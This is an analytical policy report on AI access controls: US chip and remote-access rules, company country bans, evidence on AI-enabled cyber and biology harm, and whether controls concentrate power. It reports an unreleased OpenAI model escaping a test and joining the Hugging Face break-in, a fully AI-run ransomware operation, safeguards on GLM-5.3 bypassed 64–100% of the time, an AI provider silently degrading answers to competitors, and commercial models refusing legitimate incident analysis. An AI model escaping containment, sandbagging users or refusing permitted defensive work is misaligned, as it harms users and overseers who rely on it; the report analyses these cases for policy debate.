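The new rule's licence requirement, which concerns data centres with large Chinese-owned customers, still applies to a chip's export, re-export or transfer within a country. Wiley notes that BIS narrowed its old position on cloud computing without abandoning it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, is therefore not quite right to describe the rule as treating remote access to AI chips as an export.

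The rule's limit of roughly 760 H100s per data centre or linked group still lets a Chinese developer rent enough chips from one supplier to reproduce a good model from 2024, but not to train anything near today's frontier. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips with the same rating in about two months. With 760 chips, the same job would take about five months.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers after receiving their chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". They risk losing future chips rather than being fined for using the ones they have, which may reflect doubt about how far export law reaches once the chips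 have arrived. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show a customer, are exempt. This spares Chinese shopping and video companies a good deal of trouble. The exemption may be hard to police, since the same chips can train a language model.

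Because of the risk of diversion, suppliers also need a licence for five countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Johor while a Malaysian rival there waits for a licence. The exemption has a security rationale, because American parents are easier to investigate and punish, but it also gives American companies a commercial advantage in places where local firms had been growing because of Chinese demand.

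The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip rules. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credits all of this text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such a thing before.

Congress may give controls on remote access a firmer legal basis. According to Introl, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law. The act and the chip provisions of the annual defence bill were both still pending in December, when the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), *No Red Flags*. Until a bill passes, a later administration can repeal the November rule as easily as this one repealed its predecessor's.

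### Company bans and China's own controls

American AI companies exclude more people than American law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of supported countries, and neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking requests to its developer service from unsupported countries, though eligible Chinese businesses could still use its models through Microsoft's cloud at the time.

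A Chinese company can get around a location block by opening an office in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore also barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Anthropic said such organisations could come under legal pressure to share data with intelligence services, and could use Claude to advance their own models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A start-up majority-owned by a Chinese company can't use Claude even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. It has no licence to apply for, and courts are unlikely to help because a private company is mostly free to choose its customers.

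China also restricts access. Foreign chatbots can't lawfully serve the Chinese public without completing a government filing process, so a user in Shanghai would have trouble reaching ChatGPT even if OpenAI decided to offer it there. Since 2020, China's list of restricted technology exports has included some recommendation and language technology. In January 2026, its commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. A founder who makes such a move can still be refused by an American supplier over ties to China, and Chinese rules can still prevent the company's sale.

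Li reported in *AI's new gatekeepers* (July 2026) that the American and Chinese governments were both tightening control over frontier models. Still, Chinese developers continue to publish powerful open-weight models, which anyone abroad can download. American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models secret, so in this respect foreigners have more access to Chinese AI than to American.

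### The security case

The government defends the November rule by arguing that large amounts of compute can train and run models that help China's military and intelligence services. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses it fears. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* cites an analysis in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and argues that the Communist Party erases the boundary between private firms and the military. If that is right, limiting licences to peaceful Chinese start-ups would offer little protection, because the state could take what they make.

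The argument can hold even if the controls don't keep China from building good models, because compute also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many copies of a finished model can work at once. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips might match the rival's best model but still be able to run far fewer agents to search for software flaws.

A rule based on where a company is headquartered treats a maker of hospital software and a supplier to the Chinese army alike. Officials can distinguish between them by reviewing each licence application individually, as the November rule provides for. The effect of that review will depend on how many licences they grant, and there is no record of this yet.

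### Effects on chips and Chinese models

Large numbers of restricted chips have reached China despite the export controls. Nanos and colleagues give SemiAnalysis's own estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips there need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so this would be roughly a million H100s, or fewer if many were newer chips that use more power. Even half as much would be enough for several frontier-sized clusters. Stan reports that American officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips.

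The controls also haven't kept Chinese developers far from the frontier. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. ChinaTechNews' *What Does the Latest Development from China's Moonshot AI Mean for Competitors?* (2026) reported the company's claim that K3 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and its plan to publish the weights that month. A better American model, Fable 5, had come out in June. A lag of months after nearly four years of controls will disappoint anyone who expected them to stop China. But nobody knows what Moonshot would have built with unlimited chips, so the controls may still have had some effect.

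Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. The November rule didn't start the delay. One of two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters blamed it partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times. If so, a measure that American companies took on their own slowed a competitor before the government's new rule could. Z.AI meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets it perform like models three or four times its size.

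So far there are only forecasts of the remote-access rule's effects. The same source thought it could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, though the rule still leaves 760 chips per supplier. Both forecasts come from people close to the companies, who may have reasons to exaggerate the damage or play it down. But if Moonshot's is even roughly right, rented chips had been undoing much of what the controls on chip sales were meant to achieve.

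The cloud market reacted sooner. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule. Asian data centres have been looking for American clients to replace the Chinese ones, and The Business Times reports that an Nvidia B300 chip rents for $7.19 an hour, 7% less than at the end of October. The price may have fallen for other reasons, but if it fell because Chinese customers left, everyone else who rents chips has gained a little from the rule, including start-ups that compete with the big laboratories.

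### Plans for domestic models

The June order alarmed America's allies more than years of chip controls had. Until then, a European company could assume that a paid subscription would keep working. Fried reports that France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch". Fried wants European governments to treat frontier models as critical infrastructure and plan for sudden interruptions.

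Several plans for domestic AI appeared at about the same time. RUSI lists the European Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes an open-source strategy and a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Legislation and industrial coalitions take months to prepare, so the suspension probably strengthened the case for these projects more than it caused them. It didn't cause Latam-GPT, which Chile's president announced in February, or older projects such as SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and Falcon in the Middle East.

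The spread of Chinese models also began earlier. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Low prices and open weights would attract users even without American restrictions. RUSI expects further restrictions to make developing countries more reluctant to rely on closed American models. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how many customers switched after June, and Fable was available again within three weeks.

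Domestic models also remove only part of the dependence. An order to Anthropic would not affect a British model, but its developers would probably still train it on American chips, and the US government could extend its licence requirements to Britain as it did to Brazil. A supplier's legal promise also gives limited protection. Microsoft pledged in 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe, but the June suspension ended before most courts would have held a hearing.

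Singapore shows how hard it is for a country to avoid relying on either China or the United States for AI. Its national AI programme builds on Qwen, a Chinese model that it can keep running whatever the Chinese government decides. Since November, locally owned companies have needed the US government's permission to buy more of the advanced chips to run it on.

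## Does restricting access prevent harm?

All of these controls burden honest users in some way, and supporters usually justify that burden by arguing that the controls prevent harm. Their full argument consists of four claims.

- Some AI capabilities would let a person or a small group do grave harm.
- Restricting access delays the people who would do it.
- Defenders use the delay to protect themselves and others.
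- The harm avoided is greater than the benefits lost.

Rival developers keep catching up, so in practice most supporters argue for restricting access as a way to buy time. That argument depends on the claim about defenders, which the case for a permanent restriction would not need.

### The case for restriction

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, states the claim about grave harm in its most general form. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been good for humanity or a mixed blessing, but a black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could have built a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Almost nobody would want to use one, but among billions of people a few would, and they could devastate civilisation.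 According to the hypothesis, continued progress will at some point produce such a technology, and devastation will then be extremely likely unless the world has become much better at policing individuals and at acting together. Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim to have proved it.

Taken literally, Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis supports far harsher measures than any AI control now in force. If one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, a rule that stops 99% of attackers still fails. Bostrom recognized this and considered what constant surveillance of everyone would involve.

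*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments should keep AI chips and the weights of the most capable models away from terrorists, as they already try to do with uranium, nerve agents and dangerous pathogens. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The three expect rival great powers to build strong AI anyway, and rely on deterrence to restrain them. The access controls are meant for terrorists and other rogue actors, who have less money and skill, so even imperfect controls could stop many of them. The comparison with uranium suits chips better than weights, since a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere.

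### Resilience as an alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who opposed Altman's licensing plan in 2023, developed an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their policy, which they call resilience, is to spread defences across society so that it can prevent many attacks and recover from the rest, whichever model the attackers used. Companies would use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software. Firms that sell synthetic DNA would screen orders. Hospitals would practise working without their computers.

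Some critics of restriction object mainly that it makes society brittle. They argue that people have little reason to prepare while the restrictions hold, so everyone is exposed at once when a capable model leaks or a foreign laboratory publishes one. They also argue that a model often lacks the information it needs to tell which requests to refuse. For example, a persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, depending on who receives it.

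Restricting access and building defences can complement each other. A temporary restriction does little good unless someone builds defences while it lasts, and it gives the people building them more time. The choice is harder when defenders need the same model that attackers want. Restriction then slows both, and which side it slows more is partly an empirical question.

### The harm so far

In tests, AI models can now carry out serious cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack against a company. In eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, has since built harder simulations. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026),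 two OpenAI models broke into a better-defended network in every run they completed, although AISI had not deliberately left a way in. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would not have got the same help.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviewed the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish. Attackers mostly used AI to gather information, write and debug malicious software, and compose phishing messages. It made them faster but rarely gave them a new kind of attack. In July 2026, however, investigators documented the first ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. Such operations hold a victim's data or systems hostage for payment.

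A wave of critical software flaws followed in October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes this as when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. The best-known case, PHP2Shell, involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models, and word leaked early. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, so a surge in disclosures does not necessarily mean a surge in attacks. But Lambert describes the number of flaws as rising exponentially and expects it to take a long time to level off. Lambert's best guess is that more people and resources are going into repairs in the meantime.

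There was also a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the same month. Lambert doesn't treat it as good evidence of new harm from AI, because the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of hacks.

The evidence on biology is thinner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half had only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed a core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant, but a trial this small would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. Pooling the results of the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,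 with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help).

The models in the trial are also well over a year old. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports a clear rise in its index of biological capability across successive generations of models. But the index, like most of the worrying results in this field, is based on tests, and a novice still has to do the laboratory work by hand. Happe and colleagues add that a biological laboratory costs a lot to set up, while an attacker can run another copy of a hacking tool for almost nothing. This may be why AI misuse is already common in hacking and hard to find in biology. That doesn't mean the danger in biology is smaller, because one successful attack there could kill far more people.

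### Who a restriction delays

A spy agency and a teenager have very different ways of getting around access restrictions, though supporters of restriction often speak of "bad actors" as one group. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal an AI model's weights, train a copy on its answers, buy access through a middleman or use a comparable foreign release. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and most of them can't or won't do these things. Opportunists would misuse an AI model if it were easy to get but wouldn't go to much trouble to get it.

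In the model, a developer withholds its system and each group waits for an adequate substitute. Each group has a constant acquisition rate, λ, so a member who still lacks a substitute has the same chance of getting one on any given day, and the average wait is 1/λ. Commey sets the rate at 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years.

The chance that a group is still waiting for the model after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate publication would have given the whole group the model, so e^(−λt) is also the amount of capability that publication adds.

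| Group | Acquisition rate per year | Average wait | Has a substitute after one year | Capability that publication adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 1.00 |

With these numbers, publication helps opportunists most, then defenders, then spies. Spies gain least because most of them would have had something similar anyway.

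The comparison between defenders and adversaries also depends on how useful the model is assumed to be to each. The table treats it as equally useful to both. Elsewhere Commey assumes it is somewhat more useful to adversaries, at 1.10 against 0.95 for defenders, not counting what defenders gain from one another's work. With those values, the additions at one year become 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, but at six months adversaries gain slightly more, 0.68 against 0.67. By this formula, defenders gain more only after about seven months. People who accept all the same numbers could therefore still disagree about whom publication helps if some are concerned with the next six months and others with the next two years.

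Commey chose the rates for illustration and didn't estimate them from data. Nobody has measured how long a criminal gang or a hospital takes to find a substitute.

### How soon substitutes arrive

The best available evidence on this question is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, any group can legally use it instead, so this lag is a rough upper limit on how long one developer can restrict access to a capability.

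AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. The gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

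Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October by the research group Epoch AI, reported that the cyber performance of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed at the same level on three new simulations.

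| Open-weight model | Tester | What it matched in cyber tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on a long attack | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch AI | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | AISI | Mythos 5, from June | 4 months to release, 5 to the weights |

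General benchmarks can make an open-weight model look closer to the best closed models than it is. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions, which developers can't train for. The open-weight model Kimi K3 impressed many people in July with its general ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. It never achieved the most serious result, which was running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

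Even so, a delay of about half a year is much shorter than the average waits in Commey's example, and it applies to opportunists too. One American company's restriction can't keep opportunists out for years if a Chinese company publishes an equivalent model in the autumn. Hardware can still be an obstacle. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, so a teenager who downloads the file may be unable to use it. But anyone with the hardware can host a copy and sell access, perhaps without vetting customers. Use can also be cheap. AISI estimated, from list prices, that a long simulated attack cost $85 with either of the Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far.

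AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other skills, and there seems to be no comparable public measurement for biology. The closest substitute is Epoch AI's index of general capability, which put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the leading models in the first part of 2026. The evidence on safeguards is better. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on dangerous biology questions. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model came close to the highest rate. Strict filters at the leading companies therefore protect against misuse of biology only while open-weight models remain less capable.

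Restricting access can still help defenders because the lag recurs with each generation. Defenders who always have the newest model can stay about half a year ahead of attackers who rely on open weights. GPT-6.2 Astra was already solving AISI's hardest simulation when Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the frontier level of June. The head start helps only defenders who have access to the newest model and use it.

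### Whether defenders can use the time

Commey also calculates how often a head start works. Selected defenders get the model first, and the developer publishes it τ years later. The defenders turn access into working protection at a rate μ. The head start works if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public.

At any time t, the chance that defenders are just finishing is proportional to μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries are still waiting is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

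μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The left-hand factor is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The right-hand factor is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. For illustration, suppose defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and the window is three months. With the adversary rate of 0.95 used above, defenders would win a race with no time limit 68% of the time, and either side would finish within three months 52% of the time, so the probability that defenders win before the window closes is about 0.35. Commey's baseline has slightly faster defenders (μ = 2.5) and gives 0.42.

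| Length of window | Defenders need 6 months on average (μ = 2) | Defenders need 2 years on average (μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 7% | 2% |
| 30 days | 15% | 4% |
| 3 months | 35% | 10% |
| 5 months | 48% | 16% |
| 12 months | 64% | 26% |
| No end | 68% | 34% |

A large software company might belong in the middle column and a small hospital in the right column. The 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for official review would be too short for most of them, though the trusted partners' head start is in addition to those 30 days.

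If adversaries had no chance of finding a substitute within three months, the probability would rise only from 35% to 39%. If defenders instead worked twice as fast, it would rise to 57%. For short windows, spending money on testing and installing patches would therefore probably do more good than even tighter secrecy. The adversaries' speed matters much more when the window is a year or longer.

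The formula leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders and patches that don't work. It also treats protection as a single event, but a repaired program protects only the users who install the update. A repair can even help attackers, because open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before users receive it, and anyone can read the fix to work out what was wrong. In an experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The relevant time therefore runs until users have updated, which can be long after the programmers have finished the fix.

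In 2026, Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because it considered the model very good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) then reported that simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor that benefits when open-weight models look dangerous, but their result is consistent with other findings on open-weight safeguards. Two weeks may have been too short, or no delay may be long enough to make removable safeguards strong.

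Anthropic also had a window, which Fasano and colleagues put at about five months, between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the arrival of comparable models elsewhere. To settle whether restricting access prevented harm, we would need to know how many flaws Project Glasswing's partners repaired in that time, and nobody has published that number.

### When safeguards stop the defenders

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how a restriction can hinder defenders. The company's security team had more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker to analyse. It first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. Limits on public access could not have stopped the attack, because the model mainly responsible was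 an unreleased OpenAI model.

This one case shows a need for exceptions, though Commey is right that it doesn't show that publishing weights would have prevented the attack. Commey suggests that hospitals, utilities and other critical operators keep a vetted model on their own machines for emergencies, or that providers let identified responders switch off the filters for a particular incident and review the logs afterwards.

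Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues more broadly that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a hospital can't keep up with a ransomware crew that can change its tactics in a week. Happe and colleagues largely agree for the near term, though they think the technology may eventually give far more organisations the means to test their own defences. Much depends on the defender's staff, since most hospitals don't have engineers who can set up a large model in the middle of a crisis, as Hugging Face does.

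### Opportunists and irreversible release

Withholding a model does not hinder a hostile state that already has an equivalent one, so as protection against that state, the restriction only disadvantages defenders. But publishing the model would also give it to opportunists, who gain the most from publication. They may be individually weak, but there could be a great many of them. Safeguards deter some opportunists, even if an expert can remove them in minutes. Commey's baseline assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. The tests on GLM-5.3 suggest that 62% is too high for at least some models.

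Publication also can't be undone, whereas a developer that waits can still publish later. This matters more because tests before release are unreliable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) raises the possibility that these tests are better at revealing danger than at showing that a model is safe.

Commey's model quantifies this permanence. If the hostile state will have its substitute either way, publication with safeguards is better only if its yearly net benefit exceeds 0.35 times the one-time expected loss, where 0.35 is the model's discount rate. The net benefit is the harm that defenders prevent, plus other gains, minus the extra misuse. For an expected loss of 100, the yearly net benefit must be more than 35. A small chance of an enormous loss can therefore outweigh large everyday benefits. This is a weaker but more usable form of Bostrom's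 argument, and it has the same problem, since nobody knows how large the chance is.

To see how much depends on such guesses, Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start before publishing in 31.3%, permanent controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Comparisons within the exercise are more informative, such as the finding that controlled access was best in only 2.5% of the cases where opportunistic misuse was lowest but 38.2% of those where it was highest. An estimate of the harm from opportunistic misuse would therefore be more useful than further debate about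 openness in general.

Restriction may also move risky use out of sight. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that people who lose access to monitored services turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where nobody checks what they do. In a survey by the research company Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees used banned public AI tools. This is good evidence that ordinary people get round bans, but using a banned chatbot to write a memo isn't dangerous. A would-be attacker who switches to an open-weight model becomes harder to monitor, but for now is also using a weaker tool. Gomes proposes monitored alternatives and hardware checks, and at least the monitored alternatives could start now.

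Lasting restrictions on access are easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity, even though the evidence that AI helps novices in the laboratory is weaker than the evidence that it helps hackers. In cybersecurity, defenders need the same skills as attackers and can sometimes repair a flaw within days, so it makes sense to give a wide group of defenders brief early access to a model, provided that others get it once the repairs are done. Withholding the model for longer increasingly harms defenders as open-weight models catch up. In biology, defences can take years to build, so a head start of a few months would achieve almost nothing. But very few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a filter that refuses such questions has little effect on everyone else. The filter will protect people only as long as developers of open-weight models leave those abilities out too.

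Controlled access can also cause harm, through a breach at the provider or political abuse of the controls. It was the best option in 25.8% of the cases where Commey assumed the least harm from such failures, but in only 12.7% of the cases where the assumed harm was greatest.

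## Do access controls concentrate power?

A control that keeps a model away from criminals usually still leaves it with the company that built it and the officials who approve its release. Some critics think the company and officials are the greater danger. They argue that advanced AI gives its holders power over everyone else, that access controls reserve this power for those who grant or hold permission, and that nobody can rely on such people to restrain themselves. If the critics are right, controls meant to prevent one catastrophe could cause another, in which a small group dominates the rest of society.

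### Howard's case against licensing

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued early and at length that access controls concentrate power. He was replying to "Frontier AI Regulation", a July 2023 proposal for safety standards and possible licences. Six weeks before his essay, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) had argued that history gives more reason to fear the people who control a technology than the technology itself.

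Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that people will never misuse a general-purpose model, any more than a manufacturer can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. A developer that has to promise safety must therefore keep the full model private and offer the public a narrow service. But insiders with the full model can retrain it, study its workings and use it without filters. They can also use it to build the next model faster, so their lead grows.

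Once access is restricted, everyone who wants power tries to get it through the models. Rich organisations train their own, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million, and others steal a copy or bribe someone for one. Ambitious people seek jobs at the companies that hold the models or in the departments that regulate them. A licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Enforcement would also have to reach personal computers, because their owners could train a model together over the internet. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models.

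Howard's argument depends on how powerful AI becomes. If AI stops improving, he expects licensing to be at worst unnecessary and somewhat favourable to incumbents. Exclusion becomes intolerable only if AI turns into the most powerful technology in history. This is a fair way to argue against people who favour licences because they expect AI to become that powerful.

Some of the essay has aged badly. Far fewer organisations can afford to train a frontier model than Howard expected, because training one now costs billions, not because of any licensing law. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face after escaping a test, which undercuts Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The advice to wait also relied partly on a forecast that gave transformative AI less than a 1% chance of arriving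 by 2043, which now looks much too low.

The remark about the licensing board also conflates the power to refuse permission with the power to use the model. A board that can only refuse permission can't use the model, just as the FAA can't fly the aircraft it certifies. The board becomes dangerous when it can trade its approval for things like money, obedience or its own copy of the model.

### What permitted companies can do

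Konwinski made a version of this argument in July 2026, warning of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists need the consent of a few private companies to do leading research. Konwinski doesn't think anyone planned this. Each company has good reasons to keep its best work secret, and the effects add up. Konwinski also accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, and rejects "openness at all costs".

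The essay's main example is Anthropic's policy, since reversed, of silently giving worse answers to suspected competitors. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's belief that it had the right to decide. The reversal is mildly reassuring because outside criticism worked, but critics could object only because they knew about the policy. Users can't easily tell a deliberately bad answer from an ordinary mistake, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that companies rarely do this.

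A company can also keep its best model for itself. If its engineers use the model to write software and design a successor before the public gets access, the company's lead grows with each month of delay. Most licensing proposals have a loophole for this kind of internal use. A company that used it would lose sales but strengthen its position relative to everyone outside.

### Retaliation by the government

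The contract dispute behind the "supply chain risk" designation is the clearest evidence on retaliation. The Defense Department had included Anthropic in a $200 million AI contract in July 2025. In February 2026 it demanded that the company permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to comply. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, and the next day Hegseth announced that the department would exclude Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

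Two courts have disagreed about these events. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for its criticism. She barred the administration from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under another law. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

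Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the appeals court's reasoning. A company that alleges retaliation must prove that it engaged in protected speech, the government took serious action against it, and the speech caused the action. The majority found no such causal link. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and Amodei had published a long article on the subject in January, but the department kept negotiating until the company refused the contract term. The dissenting judge did not rule on the free-speech question because she concluded that the law did not authorise the exclusion.

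Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warned that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

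If the September ruling stands, a company may have a legal claim when officials punish it for its opinions, but not when they punish it for refusing a demand. A government that reviews every new model has many chances to make demands. But the ruling concerned purchasing, so it doesn't automatically extend to release controls. A government has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to decide what a company may sell to others.

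People who distrust companies can cite the same dispute. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to block authorised work. If an army depends on a model that its maker can change or withdraw, the maker has some power over national defence that voters did not give it. Anthropic used that power to resist surveillance and autonomous weapons, but another company might use it for worse aims.

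### Favours and demands about content

Officials can also use access to help their friends. The Center for American Progress gave the example of one party getting a new model before an election while its opponent went without. The damage would depend on how long the head start lasted and how much better the model was. A 12-day head start in the spring, as long as the one for GPT-5.6, would probably not change an election. But the partners' head start has no fixed limit. A party with a much stronger model for a whole campaign could use it to write and test thousands of messages, or to find and fix security flaws in its own computers while its opponent's remained open.

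The Center's other example is a president who holds back one company's model and clears that of a competitor in which he or his family has invested. This seems easier to get away with than favouring a party, since officials can nearly always find some safety reason for a delay. A delay of a few weeks could win the competitor large contracts. No such case is publicly known.

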